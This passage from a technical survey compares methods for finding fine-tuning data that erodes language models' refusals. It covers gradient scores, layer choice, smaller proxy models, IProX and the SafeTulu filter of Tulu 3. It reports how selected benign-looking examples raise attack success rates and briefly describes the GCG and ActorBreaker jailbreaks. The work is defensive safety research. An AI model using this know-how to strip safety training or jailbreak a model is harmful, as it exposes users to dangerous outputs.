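Safety screening might need less warm-up than task selection because refusals can disappear early in training. When He and colleagues fine-tuned on their 100 top-scoring examples in batches of 20, one epoch took only five steps and produced an ASR of 48.8%. Five epochs produced 54.8%. Most of the damage happened while the weights were still close to those used for scoring, whereas a skill such as multilingual question answering may build up over the whole run. Another possible reason is that an aligned model has already learned to refuse, so its gradients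 can be used to identify what would weaken that tendency. Both explanations are conjectures, since none of these studies compared the ASR from one checkpoint with the ASR from four.

He et al. suggest using more checkpoints to find examples that are harmful throughout training and under different settings. A score computed only on the starting model may also miss some kinds of harm. In one model, for example, Reddy et al. could link insecure code to broader misbehaviour much better after the model had trained on that code than before.

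Warm-up also carries a risk specific to safety. A random sample of unscreened data contains some of the examples the screen is meant to find, and training on them can damage the scoring model. Hu and colleagues' filter failed after its scoring model had trained on harmful data, so a developer who uses warm-up should check that every checkpoint still refuses harmful requests.

### Why the last blocks are cheaper than the first

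A transformer is a stack of similar blocks, and the backward pass runs through them from last to first. The program can stop the backward pass after four blocks if it only needs weight gradients for the last four, but it must pass input gradients through every later block to get weight gradients for the first four.

For a model with $P$ weights spread evenly over 28 blocks, the operations per token are:

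| Blocks scored | Forward pass | Input gradients | Weight gradients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 28 | $2P$ | $2P$ | $2P$ | $6P$ |
| First 4 | $2P$ | $2P$ | $0.3P$ | $4.3P$ |
| Last 4 | $2P$ | $0.3P$ | $0.3P$ | $2.6P$ |

Scoring the last blocks also saves memory, because the program needs to keep activations only for those blocks. It can then process larger batches.

Reddy and colleagues chose the number of final blocks for SimpleLoRIF with the same mathematics test they used for projection size, which did not involve refusals. Four blocks gave an AUC of 0.684, two gave about 0.65, and six or eight added little. They used the last blocks because these take less compute, and varied only the number of blocks. They did not test the same number of blocks from the middle of the model.

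Using four blocks probably makes the method about twice as fast. The reported "91.53% speedup" could mean that the program ran 1.9 times as fast or that it took 91.53% less time, making it almost 12 times as fast, but the first reading fits the operation counts better. Going from $6P$ to $2.6P$ operations makes the program 2.3 times as fast. If the full version already avoids forming weight gradients, as LoGRA's projection allows, its operation count is closer to $4P$ and the factor is about 1.7. Even removing the backward pass would give only a factor of three, because the forward pass still runs through the whole model. A twelvefold gain would therefore require the hardware to work at least four times as efficiently, which is more than larger batches are likely to provide.

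### Where in the model is refusal decided?

The last blocks may be a poor choice if much earlier layers determine whether the model refuses. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for the layer that most affects refusals. They scaled each layer's weights up or down by 10% or 20% and counted how many harmless but suspicious-sounding requests the model then refused. The 13th layer had the largest effect in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the 18th in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They started the search at the 11th layer because they assumed earlier ones have little to do with safety.

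They then ranked training data by hidden states, without gradients. Like the two-sided gradient score, their method subtracts an example's similarity to safe answers from its similarity to harmful ones. They ranked Alpaca separately with each layer from the 11th to the 31st and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the top 1,000 examples from each ranking. The 13th layer's ranking produced the highest ASR.

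These results do not rule out using the last blocks for gradient scoring. A layer's weight gradient depends on the activations that enter it, and activations in the last blocks contain information from the layers below. A score limited to those blocks can therefore detect that an example concerns refusal, but not how the example would change the weights of the 13th layer, which fine-tuning may also alter. Scoring that layer alone in a 32-block model would take about $3.3P$ operations per token, compared with $2.5P$ for the last four blocks, so a direct comparison would be feasible.

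GradSafe, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2024 to detect unsafe prompts, selects individual weights instead of layers. It uses reference examples to identify safety-sensitive weights, then examines only their gradients. This shortens the gradient vectors but saves less computation than stopping the backward pass early, because the pass must still reach the lowest selected weight. GradSafe also pairs every prompt with the fixed answer "Sure", so as a data filter it gives two examples with the same prompt the same score, even if one answer complies and the other refuses.

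Li, Li and colleagues compared these methods by fine-tuning on each one's 1,000 top-ranked examples. The ASR on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was as follows; a higher figure means that the method found more damaging data:

| Model and dataset | Random | GradSafe | He and colleagues' score | Middle-layer hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 15.0% | 16.0% | 35.0% | 35.5% |
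| Llama 3, Dolly | 39.3% | 82.0% | 75.0% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 18.5% | 5.0% | 12.5% | 39.0% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 51.0% | 60.5% | 50.5% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 11.0% | 10.0% | 24.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 36.0% | 60.0% | 60.5% | 86.5% |

GradSafe clearly beat random selection on Dolly. On Alpaca, it beat random selection by one point for Llama 3 and did worse than random selection for the other two models, so restricting the score to safety-sensitive weights does not reliably improve it. GradSafe's fixed answer may explain the weak Alpaca results as much as its choice of weights does. The score of He and colleagues, computed over all weights, did no better than random selection on Llama 3.1.

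Scoring with middle-layer hidden states identified damaging data in all six cases and needed only forward passes. He et al. had found that hidden states gave inconsistent results across datasets, but they used the final layer and compared candidates only with harmful examples. Either difference could explain the better results here.

### The dispute over first and last layers

Researchers who study influence in general have also disagreed about which layers to use. For years, many computed gradients only for the last layer because this takes the least computation. Yeh, Taly and colleagues argued in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) that this choice makes scores less informative because of what they call the cancellation effect.

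Suppose 100 training examples push a shared weight up and another 100 push it down by the same amount. The weight ends where it started, so these updates have no net effect on the trained model. Yet each example has a large gradient for that weight, which adds a large positive or negative term to the example's score. Yeh and colleagues measure this cancellation by dividing the total length of the individual updates to a layer by the distance between the layer's starting and final weights. A high ratio means most of the updates cancelled out.

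They tested the idea on a small convolutional network that sorts news articles by topic. For each layer, they removed the training examples that appeared, based on that layer, to support a prediction most. They then retrained the network and measured the change in its output for the correct class. A larger drop means the layer is more useful for identifying influential examples.

| Layer used for scores | Average similarity between examples' gradients | Cancellation ratio | Change after removal |
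|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 0.035 | 1,863 | −0.077 |
| Second | 0.075 | 2,019 | −0.075 |
| Third | 0.21 | 3,126 | +0.012 |
| Last | 0.23 | 2,966 | −0.016 |
| All | not reported | 2,368 | −0.065 |

The first layer did slightly better than all layers together, and the last did poorly. Yeh and colleagues explain that later layers apply logic shared by many examples, so different examples produce similar gradients there. The first layer is the embedding layer, which stores a separate vector for each word, so two texts affect the same vector only if they share a word. The score can still link texts with different wording, because the gradient at a shared start or end marker also depends on the rest of the text.

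Their evidence comes from classifiers, and they caution that the finding about last layers may not hold for models that generate text. Cancellation may also be weaker in a two-sided safety score, because subtracting the safe gradient removes much of what the references share.

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, dispute both the explanation and the conclusion. They added noise to the training data for eight language-understanding tasks and fine-tuned four models, from RoBERTa-Large to Mistral 7B. They scored the data separately with the embeddings, four groups of attention layers and the classification head. For each score, they removed the 30% of examples with the worst ratings and retrained the models, repeating each configuration with ten random seeds. Middle attention layers generally gave the best results, and the cancellation ratio did not reliably predict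 which layers would work.

Vitel and Chhabra also question adding or averaging scores across layers, because one layer with large gradients can outweigh all the others. Suppose example A scores 10 in one layer and 0 in two others, while B scores 0, 1 and 1. Adding the scores puts A ahead, 10 to 2, although B ranks higher in two of the three layers. Vitel and Chhabra found that adding ranks instead of scores often beat averaging, as did a voting scheme. A safety screen could use either method, but it would have to store a separate score for each layer.

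Finding corrupted training data is a different problem from finding data that weakens refusals, but this work and that of Li, Li and colleagues both suggest using the model's middle layers. The embedding score and SimpleLoRIF, which uses the last four blocks, both leave those layers out.

### Is the start of the answer enough?

He et al. compute the loss on only the first ten tokens of each answer, because the opening usually shows whether the model is refusing or helping. Fine-tuning on the 100 top-ranked examples gave an attack success rate of 54.8% when the ranking used ten tokens and 44.8% when it used five. For the bottom 100, the rates were 6.5% and 5.8%. Differences of ten points between random seeds are common in their experiments, so the advantage of ten tokens over five is uncertain.

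Cutting answers short leaves the gradient of the first ten tokens' loss unchanged, since the model predicts each token only from those before it. It also reduces the bias towards short answers, because most examples now contribute the same number of tokens. The computation saved depends on the dataset, since the program must still process the whole prompt. From the average lengths that Xia and colleagues report for their four datasets, the savings would be roughly:

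| Dataset | Prompt tokens | Answer tokens | Tokens saved by keeping ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN V2 | 356 | 31 | 5% |
| CoT | 266 | 53 | 14% |
| Dolly | 118 | 91 | 39% |
| Open Assistant 1 | 35 | 213 | 82% |

Truncation thus saves the most on long answers, but it also leaves out the most text there. If an answer opens with a warning and then provides harmful instructions, like the jailbreak example that LoRIF found in OLMo's training data, the first ten tokens would cover little more than the warning.

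Reddy and colleagues found that truncation worked in their mathematics test, but they considered it risky for longer documents and score whole examples instead. Li, Li and colleagues also describe He and colleagues' score as noisy and hard to scale to long outputs. They compared against the ten-token version, so truncation might explain the score's poor results on Llama 3.1, but they did not test the score on full answers.

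A developer could compute both the full-length and opening-token scores and review any example that ranks high on either. This takes more work than full-length scoring alone, so it makes sense only if the opening tokens add useful information, as He and colleagues believe.

### How many reference examples?

Hu and colleagues found that a single harmful request is enough, but their choice of candidates may have made it easy for different requests to produce similar rankings. The candidates came in equal numbers from two benign and three harmful datasets, and the benign examples generally score lower. Two requests could both produce that broad difference but rank the examples within Alpaca quite differently.

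He and colleagues' results were much more sensitive to the number of harmful examples. When they used five instead of ten, the ASR of the top 100 fell by more than two thirds, while that of the bottom 100 barely changed. This difference may arise because every request in GradShield concerns the same choice between "I" and "Sure", so its gradients probably have much in common. The gradients of written answers to different requests share less, and averaging several of them helps to cancel what is specific to each.

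The choice of examples may matter as well as their number. He and colleagues suspect that harmful references from a single category give a clearer average than a diverse set. They also compared nearly identical refusals with more varied ones as safe references, using hate speech examples as the harmful references. Uniform refusals gave an ASR of 34.8% for the top 100, varied ones 24.1%, and both together 40.2%. The standard deviations were between 12 and 20 points, too large to rank the three.

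Using fewer references saves almost no computation, because the program averages them first. The main work is writing or collecting the harmful answers, which GradShield avoids. A developer who already has several dozen suitable references therefore has little reason to use only one.

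## Can a smaller model score data for a larger one?

Even with fewer checkpoints, layers or tokens, the target model still has to process every candidate. A smaller proxy model can process them instead. The number of operations is proportional to the number of weights, so scoring data with a 1-billion-weight proxy takes about a seventh of the arithmetic of scoring it with a 7-billion-weight target. This is less than half the arithmetic of a single forward pass through the target. Proxies have often selected data that strongly affected a larger model, especially one from the same family. But most of these experiments measured the selected data's effect on the larger model without comparing the two models' rankings, and few of them concerned safety.

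### What the two models must have in common

The weights of two different models can't be compared directly. Their gradients have different lengths, and no weight in one model corresponds to a particular weight in the other. The safety score avoids this problem because it is a single number, which each model computes entirely from its own gradients. Write $g_M(z)$ for a candidate's normalised gradient in model $M$, and $v_M$ for the difference between the harmful and safe reference gradients in the same model. A proxy $Q$ can replace the target $T$ if, for any two candidates $z_1$ and $z_2$,

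$$\langle g_Q(z_1), v_Q\rangle > \langle g_Q(z_2), v_Q\rangle \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \langle g_T(z_1), v_T\rangle > \langle g_T(z_2), v_T\rangle.$$

Xia and colleagues say that the inner products between examples' gradients should be roughly equal in both models. This is stricter than ranking requires, because a proxy whose scores were all half as large as the target's would rank the examples in the same order.

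For a two-sided score, the order must hold for the difference between the harmful and safe similarities. A proxy can order the candidates correctly by each similarity and still get the difference wrong, as in this made-up example:

| Model | Candidate | Harmful similarity | Safe similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Target | B | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Proxy | A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
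| Proxy | B | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

In both models, A is more similar than B to the harmful answers and to the safe ones. However, the target model ranks A as less dangerous than B, while the proxy ranks it as more dangerous.

Proxy errors are also harder to control than projection errors, which shrink at a known rate as the projection dimension increases. The disagreement between two models follows no such formula, and it may affect a whole type of example at once. For instance, if a small model can't do arithmetic, its gradients on mathematics examples may mostly reflect wrong sums, while the gradients of a larger model that gets the sums right mostly reflect the format of the answers. If the format weakens refusals, the small model's scores could be too low for every mathematics example in the dataset.

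For a safety screen, the proxy should also refuse harmful requests before scoring begins, just as a target used for scoring must. A small base model without safety training may not refuse them. A proxy from another model family may also split text into tokens differently, so a score based on the first ten tokens of an answer would cover a different stretch of text in each model.

### Examples chosen with a 7B model also damage a 13B model

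The most direct evidence on safety comes from He and colleagues. They took the sets of 100 examples that they had selected with Llama-2-7B-Chat and fine-tuned Llama-2-13B-Chat on them with the same settings. The table gives the average ASR over five runs:

| Training data | 7B, Alpaca | 7B, Dolly | 13B, Alpaca | 13B, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% | 28.8% | 19.7% |
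| Top 100 by gradients | 66.5% | 53.3% | 61.8% | 64.3% |
| Top 100 by hidden states | 71.0% | 31.8% | 71.8% | 63.1% |

The gradient selections clearly carried over to the larger model. On Dolly, their lead over random data was about 45 points in both models. On Alpaca, it shrank from 54 points to 33, mostly because random data did more damage to the 13B model.

These figures are weaker evidence of how well the two models' rankings agree. The hidden-state selection from Dolly did twice as much damage to the 13B model as to the 7B model used to make it. Better agreement can't explain that, since the 7B model's ranking already matches itself perfectly. The larger model may have been easier to damage under these settings. Training it on 100 openly harmful examples gave an ASR of 65.2%, close to the results for three of the four selections, so the test may have little room left to distinguish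 a good selection from a slightly better one.

A proxy could also succeed by recognising a broad type of data. When He and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on 100 randomly chosen mathematics examples from Alpaca, the ASR was 56.3%, only ten points lower than with gradient selection. If a proxy recognised mathematics questions but ranked them randomly, its top 100 would therefore do nearly as much damage as the target's own top 100, though the two lists might share hardly any examples. Such a proxy would be useful to an attacker who needs 100 damaging examples, but less useful to a developer who wants to remove the most dangerous tenth of a mathematics dataset and keep the rest.

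He and colleagues did not select data with the 13B model itself, which would have shown how much the smaller model missed. They also did not fine-tune the 13B model on the lowest-ranked examples, which a screen would keep.

### Transfer between sizes and families in LESS

Xia and colleagues did compare a proxy's selections with the target's own, though for skills instead of safety. They used Llama-2-7B to choose 5% of their instruction data, then trained Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, a model from another developer, on the selection. The scores are averages of three random seeds:

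| Target and benchmark | Random 5% | Chosen with Llama-2-7B | Chosen with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, MMLU | 53.4 | 54.6 | 54.0 |
| Llama-2-13B, TydiQA | 53.0 | 57.5 | 54.6 |
| Llama-2-13B, BBH | 47.0 | 49.9 | 50.6 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 60.0 | 60.6 | 61.8 |
| Mistral-7B, TydiQA | 56.9 | 61.7 | 60.3 |
| Mistral-7B, BBH | 54.5 | 56.0 | 56.0 |

Data selected by the proxy beat random data in all six cases and did about as well as data selected by the target itself. Xia and colleagues conclude that the gradient inner products must be roughly equal in the two models. Their results are compatible with that, but equal inner products would produce nearly the same selections and therefore nearly equal scores. On TydiQA, the 13B model scored 2.9 points higher with the proxy's data than with its own. Either the two selections differed in ways that affected the score, or the benchmark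 is too noisy to show whether they agreed.

The computational savings in this experiment were modest. A 7B proxy roughly halves the arithmetic for a 13B target but saves nothing on the first pass for another 7B model. The larger benefit is that one index of stored gradients can be reused for several targets.

To test much smaller proxies, Xia and colleagues used Pythia, a family of models that differ mainly in size. They selected data for TydiQA with three small Pythia models and trained larger ones on it:

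| Target | Random 5% | Chosen with 14M | Chosen with 410M | Chosen with 1B | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 12.3 | 12.9 | 11.5 | 17.2 | 13.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 27.2 | 27.2 | 28.0 | 30.9 | 35.5 |
| Pythia-12B | 14.9 | 17.7 | 19.4 | 32.6 | 33.2 |

Xia and colleagues find it surprising that even the 14M model, which can't answer the benchmark's questions itself, selects useful data for larger ones, but the evidence for this is thin. The 14M model's selection only tied with random data for the 6.9B model. It gained 2.8 points for the 12B model, but each figure comes from a single run, and the runs varied a great deal. With random data, the 12B model scored 12 points below the 6.9B model and even below its own score before fine-tuning. The evidence for the 1B selector is stronger, since it beat random data for all three targets.

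Data chosen with the Pythia models did not reliably help Llama-2-7B. It scored 52.7 with random data, and 48.7, 53.0 and 51.7 with data chosen by the three Pythia models, in order of size. Xia and colleagues conclude that transfer between families is unpredictable, particularly when the models differ greatly in ability. This would fit the success with Mistral-7B, which is closer to Llama-2-7B in size and ability than any of the Pythia models.

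### SEAL: transferring a learned ranking

A safety filter can also learn its ranking instead of computing it from gradient similarities. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, give each of the $N$ candidates an adjustable weight $w_i$ in the training loss. They then look for the weights that produce the safest model, as measured by its loss on $M$ examples $z'_j$ with safe answers:

$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell\big(z'_j;\hat\theta_w\big), \qquad\text{where } \hat\theta_w \text{ minimises } \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\ell(z_i;\theta).$$

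This is a bilevel problem, because evaluating one choice of data weights involves training a model on the weighted data. Shen and colleagues approximate the solution by training two copies of the model while learning the weights. One copy trains only on the weighted candidates, and the other also trains on the safe examples. If a candidate has a higher loss in the second copy, it probably conflicts with the safe examples, and the method lowers its weight. The forward-pass version of the safety score makes a similar comparison between two copies with slightly shifted parameters.

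In most experiments, Shen and colleagues saved memory by dropping the copy that trains on candidates alone. This version lowers the weights of examples whose loss stays high in the remaining copy, so it may penalize examples that are difficult rather than unsafe. Their lowest-ranked examples for Llama-3-8B-Instruct include a request to train a dog to attack people and a harmless sentence about the headquarters of the European University Association.

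Shen and colleagues describe their "data selector" as transferable between models. The selector consists of one learned number per training example, so another model can reuse the ranking of those examples, but the selector can't score new data.

For the transfer test they combined 90,000 ordinary instructions with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones from a red-teaming dataset, a collection of attempts to make a model misbehave. They learned one ranking with Pythia-2.8B, after safety training, and another with the 3.8-billion-weight Phi-3-mini. They then fine-tuned Merlinite-7B, a derivative of Mistral-7B, on the top-ranked part of each list. GPT-4 compared the answers of each resulting model with those of a Merlinite model that had trained on all the data. The table gives the average win rate on two safety test sets, in points above the 50% that would mean no difference:

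| Share of data kept | Ranked with Pythia-2.8B | Ranked with Phi-3-mini | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +15.7 | +19.1 | +5.0 |
| 20% | +14.5 | +14.2 | +15.2 |

Both proxies clearly improved safety compared with random selection when Shen and colleagues kept 80% of the data, but neither did when they kept 20%. A random 20% still contains about 4,400 potentially unsafe examples, but the model trains for far fewer steps, so it has less opportunity to stop refusing harmful requests. According to Shen and colleagues, models trained on selections in this range were already about as safe as Merlinite was before fine-tuning, so a better ranking could do little to improve safety.

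The unsafe examples make up about a fifth of this mixture and come from a separate source, so keeping 80% suits the data unusually well. Shen and colleagues explain the transfer by saying that safe, high-quality data has merits that hold for any model. That is plausible for openly harmful answers, which many models could recognise, but less certain for lists and arithmetic, whose effect depends on how a particular model has learned to refuse. In a separate experiment without a smaller proxy, they ranked ordinary data for Llama-2-7B-Chat and removed the worst tenth. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, the resulting model had a win rate of 52.6%, slightly below the 53.5% for random removal.

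SEAL was slow even with a smaller model. Learning the ranking took 14 hours with Pythia-2.8B and 20 hours with Phi-3-mini, while fine-tuning Merlinite-7B on all the data took 16 hours. Shen and colleagues did not learn a ranking with Merlinite-7B, so the results don't show how the smaller models' rankings compare in quality with one from the larger model.

### Loss curves from a very small model

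Some proxy methods compute no per-example gradients. *SMALLTOLARGE (S2L)* (Yang, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) trains a small model on the dataset and records each example's loss at several points during training. It groups examples with similar loss curves and draws the same number from each group, or the whole group if it is too small. This favours rare kinds of examples and removes repetition.

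The proxy can be very small. Yang and colleagues used models with as few as 70 million weights to choose data for targets with up to 7 billion. On a collection of 262,040 mathematics problems, training on 11% of the data matched the results of training on all of it. They also found that examples grouped together using Pythia-70M had similar loss curves in Pythia-2.8B, even where the curves had a different shape from those in the smaller model.

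Yang and colleagues prove that two examples with similar loss curves in the proxy have similar gradients in the target. The proof assumes that each example's loss curve is similar in the two models, which is much of what a developer would want to know about a proxy. Their bound also includes a term for curvature and the size of the weights, which remains even if all the curves match exactly.

A loss curve doesn't show the direction of the gradient, which matters for safety. Suppose a model's losses on a refusal and on a compliant answer follow the same curve during training, falling from 2.0 to 0.5. The first example strengthens refusals and the second weakens them, but S2L has no reference examples to tell them apart. It can therefore make a dataset smaller and more varied, but it can't rank the examples by danger.

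The forward-pass method could still turn a small proxy's losses into a safety score. With a proxy one tenth the size of the target, this would take $0.4P$ operations per token instead of $6P$, where $P$ is the number of weights in the target. The score would be affected by the differences between the proxy and the target, and by the method's rounding and length problems.

### Building a proxy from the target model

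Ready-made proxies come only in the sizes that model families offer. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* presents IProX, a method that compresses the target model into a proxy of a size the developer chooses. The proxy's initial weights are derived from the target's.

The compression replaces each weight matrix $W$ with a product of two thinner matrices, $W \approx XY$, where $X$ has $r$ columns and $Y$ has $r$ rows. A smaller rank $r$ gives a smaller proxy. The standard way to find $X$ and $Y$ is singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into independent directions ordered by strength. Keeping the $r$ strongest directions gives the product closest to $W$, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries.

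A model compressed in this way can keep nearly the same loss while its gradients change a lot, because two functions with almost the same values can have very different slopes. For example, $x$ and $x + 0.01\sin(100x)$ never differ by more than 0.01, but the first has a constant slope of 1 while the second's slope varies between 0 and 2. The IProX paper reports a similar effect in a four-layer network trained on synthetic data. With mild compression, the loss stayed fairly stable, while the Spearman correlation between the influence scores of the compressed and original networks fell much faster.

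IProX therefore changes what the compression tries to preserve. As before, let $a$ be the input to a layer and $b$ the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. If compression changes $W$ by an error $E$, the loss on an example changes by about $b^\top E a$. IProX minimises the average square of this change, which is approximately

$$\big\| C_b^{1/2}\,(W - XY)\,C_a^{1/2} \big\|^2, \qquad C_a = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top],\quad C_b = \mathbb{E}[bb^\top].$$

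The matrices $C_a$ and $C_b$ give more weight to errors where inputs are usually large or where the loss is sensitive to the layer's output. The method multiplies $W$ by their square roots, applies SVD to the result, keeps the strongest directions and then reverses the multiplication.

For example, suppose $W$ is a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 2, and the proxy can keep only one direction. Ordinary SVD keeps the 3. But if the first input is typically 0.1 and the second 1, and the loss is equally sensitive to both outputs, the reweighted values are 0.3 and 2, so IProX keeps the 2. Dropping the 2 would change the layer's output by about 2, whereas dropping the 3 changes it by only 0.3.

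The theoretical link between this objective and influence is weaker than it appears. The quantity $b^\top E a$ is a change in loss, and a compressed model can preserve the loss without preserving gradients. To get from preserved loss to preserved gradients, the proof assumes that $b$ and $Ea$ are never close to perpendicular. In layers with thousands of dimensions, unrelated vectors usually are close to perpendicular, so the guarantee is loose and the support for the reweighting is mainly experimental.

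### Aligning the proxy's gradients with the target's

Small errors in each layer add up across the network, so IProX trains the compressed model further. It can't compare the gradient of $W$ directly with those of $X$ and $Y$, which have different shapes. Instead it takes the target's gradient $G$ for the layer and computes what the gradients of the two thin matrices would be if the proxy agreed with the target:

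$$\nabla_X \ell = G\,Y^\top, \qquad \nabla_Y \ell = X^\top G.$$

These are the same products that give a LoRA adapter its gradients. Training then raises the cosine similarity between the proxy's gradients and these targets. A second term in the training loss keeps the proxy's output probabilities close to the target model's, so that matching gradients doesn't worsen the proxy's predictions.

Both stages need little data. The experiments with Dolly used a random 1% of its roughly 15,000 examples. A tenth of this sample, about 15 examples, supplied the inputs and gradients for compression, and alignment used the rest.

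### Results for Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B

The IProX team scored Dolly with each proxy, fine-tuned all the weights of the target on the top 5%, and averaged its results on MMLU, BBH and TyDiQA:

| Target | Scoring model | Weights in scoring model | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Target itself | 4B | 64.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ready-made Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7B | 63.81 |
| Qwen3-4B | IProX | 3.1B | 65.32 |
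| Qwen3-4B | IProX | 2.2B | 64.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | IProX | 1.5B | 64.18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Target itself | 3B | 49.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ready-made Llama 3.2 1B | 1B | 47.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | IProX | 2.5B | 48.97 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | IProX | 1.8B | 47.94 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | IProX | 1.3B | 47.54 |

For Qwen3-4B, the built 1.5B proxy beat the larger ready-made one by 0.37 points. This is a small difference for single runs, since Xia and colleagues saw standard deviations of up to 2.4 points between seeds on individual benchmarks. The smallest built proxy also beat the ready-made one in the two other model families tested, Gemma3 and Qwen2, but there it had considerably more weights. The table has no row for random data, so it doesn't show how much of the possible gain any proxy achieved.

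Selecting data with the 3.1B proxy for Qwen3-4B gave a higher score than selecting it with Qwen3-4B. The IProX paper takes such cases as a sign that smaller models sometimes choose better data. The result is harder to interpret for a screen meant to reproduce the target's ranking. A proxy that agreed perfectly with the target would select the same examples and get the same score, so a higher score comes from disagreement or noise.

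IProX has a clearer advantage over ordinary compression. When the team replaced the reweighted SVD with the standard one for Llama 3.2 3B and kept the alignment stage, the average fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points at all three proxy sizes. Each of these proxies did worse than the ready-made 1B model, so a developer without a method like IProX would do better to download a smaller model than to compress the target. Two other ways of saving computation also did worse than the 1B model. One kept only the 70% of blocks that change the hidden states most, and the other trained a small model to predict influence scores from a sample.

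Scoring took about 90 minutes on one GPU with the full Llama 3.2 3B and about 40 with the ready-made 1B model. A built proxy took 5 to 7 minutes to build and 38 to 44 to score the data, roughly half the time of full scoring in total. Those ranges cover all three proxy sizes, so compressing from 2.5 to 1.3 billion weights saved only a few minutes. At these speeds, the 2.5B proxy is the natural choice. It beats the ready-made 1B model by 1.6 points and takes about ten minutes longer.

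The savings are limited because IProX leaves the embedding and output layers uncompressed, and quality falls as the rank shrinks. With 90% compression, the proxy for Llama 3.2 3B scored 46.67, below the ready-made 1B model. But a proxy reduces the work per gradient, so a developer can combine it with random projection or fewer checkpoints.

### Would a built proxy preserve refusals?

IProX's tests measure task performance, not refusals or ASR. Safety may be a harder case because the compression preserves what matters for the sample used to build the proxy. About 15 ordinary examples from Dolly are unlikely to include a harmful request, so the method could discard the directions that govern refusal. The theory suggests the same risk because its bound gets looser as the reference examples become less like the candidates, and harmful requests are very unlike ordinary instructions.

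The composition of the sample did affect IProX's results on tasks. Replacing 30% of it with artificial blends of other examples lowered the smallest Llama proxy's average from 47.54 to 46.48. A developer building a proxy for safety could add harmful requests to the sample, paired with both refusals and compliant answers, so that the compression and alignment stages account for them. Before scoring a dataset, the developer could also send the proxy a few hundred harmful requests. If the proxy answers many that the target refuses, its scores probably can't be trusted.

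## What does it cost and achieve to screen a million examples?

Reddy and colleagues scored 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about eight GPU-hours and removed the highest-scoring fifth. Models trained on the rest resisted one jailbreak attack clearly better and another somewhat better. For a model with 8 billion weights, scoring took about 8% of the GPU time of one training epoch. That share is much larger for small models. GradShield, which scores with the target model itself, takes about as much GPU time as a full epoch.

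### From Tulu 3 to SafeTulu

The dataset was Tulu 3, a public mixture of chat, code, mathematics, science and safety examples. Reddy and colleagues used SimpleLoRIF to turn it into a filtered version, SafeTulu, in four steps:

1. A small proxy, Qwen 3 0.6B, computed a gradient for every example. The program kept only the last four transformer blocks and stored each layer's projected gradient in the rank-one form that Li and colleagues designed for LoRIF.
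2. The same proxy computed gradients for the reference examples, 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, a public set of answers with safety labels.
3. The program grouped the references into clusters with similar gradients and compared each candidate with the average gradient of every cluster.
4. Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of examples that were most similar to their nearest cluster, about 188,000 in all.

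Let $p_\ell$ and $q_\ell$ be the two vectors that the program stores for layer $\ell$. The inner product of a candidate $z$ with the average of a cluster $c$ is then

$$\frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{t\in c}\sum_{\ell}\big(p_\ell^{z}\cdot p_\ell^{t}\big)\big(q_\ell^{z}\cdot q_\ell^{t}\big),$$

where $t$ runs over the $|c|$ references in the cluster. The program then normalises the result.

Using clusters instead of one overall average can change the ranking. Suppose half the references have the gradient $(1, 0)$ and half have $(0, 1)$. A candidate with the gradient $(1, 0)$ has a similarity of 0.71 to the overall average, and a candidate with $(0.71, 0.71)$ has a similarity of 1, so the second ranks higher. Clusters reverse this order because the first candidate exactly matches half the references, while the second matches none of them exactly.

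SimpleLoRIF's score uses no safe references, which is surprising because He and colleagues found that rankings based on harmful references alone were useless or even reversed. SimpleLoRIF may succeed because it uses thousands of references instead of ten, compares candidates with clusters, or uses whole answers instead of their first ten tokens. Reddy and colleagues did not test these explanations separately and tried only one reference set.

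Scoring took 61 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, or 31 milliseconds of GPU time per example. At that rate, the references would add about three minutes. LESS took 48 hours on one A100 to compute a similar number of gradients, but its model was more than ten times as large and its GPU was slower.

The stored index is small. Four blocks of Qwen 3 contain 28 large weight matrices, and storing 64 numbers for each gives 1,792 numbers per example. At 2 bytes each, that is 3.6 KB per example and about 3.4 GB for the dataset. Full gradients of the same small model would take 1.1 petabytes. Because the vectors are so short, even comparing every candidate with every reference would add well under 1% to the arithmetic.

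### How well the filtered data protected models

Reddy and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and three smaller models, from the Qwen 3, Llama 3.2 and Olmo 2 families, on five versions of Tulu 3. One version was the full dataset, and another lacked a random 20%. They made the other three by removing the 20% ranked worst by a language-model judge, the two-sided score of He and colleagues, or SimpleLoRIF.

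They tested the models with two attacks on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) appends a string of tokens to the request and uses the model's own gradients to find a string that makes compliance more likely. ActorBreaker spreads the request over a conversation that starts with innocent-looking questions about related people or objects, and rewrites questions that the model refuses. The table gives the average ASR over three random seeds, with standard errors:

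| Model and attack | Full data | Random removal | Judge | He and colleagues' score | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.7B, GCG | 47.7 ± 0.7% | 52.0 ± 2.1% | 47.3 ± 1.2% | 46.3 ± 2.6% | 37.0 ± 1.5% |
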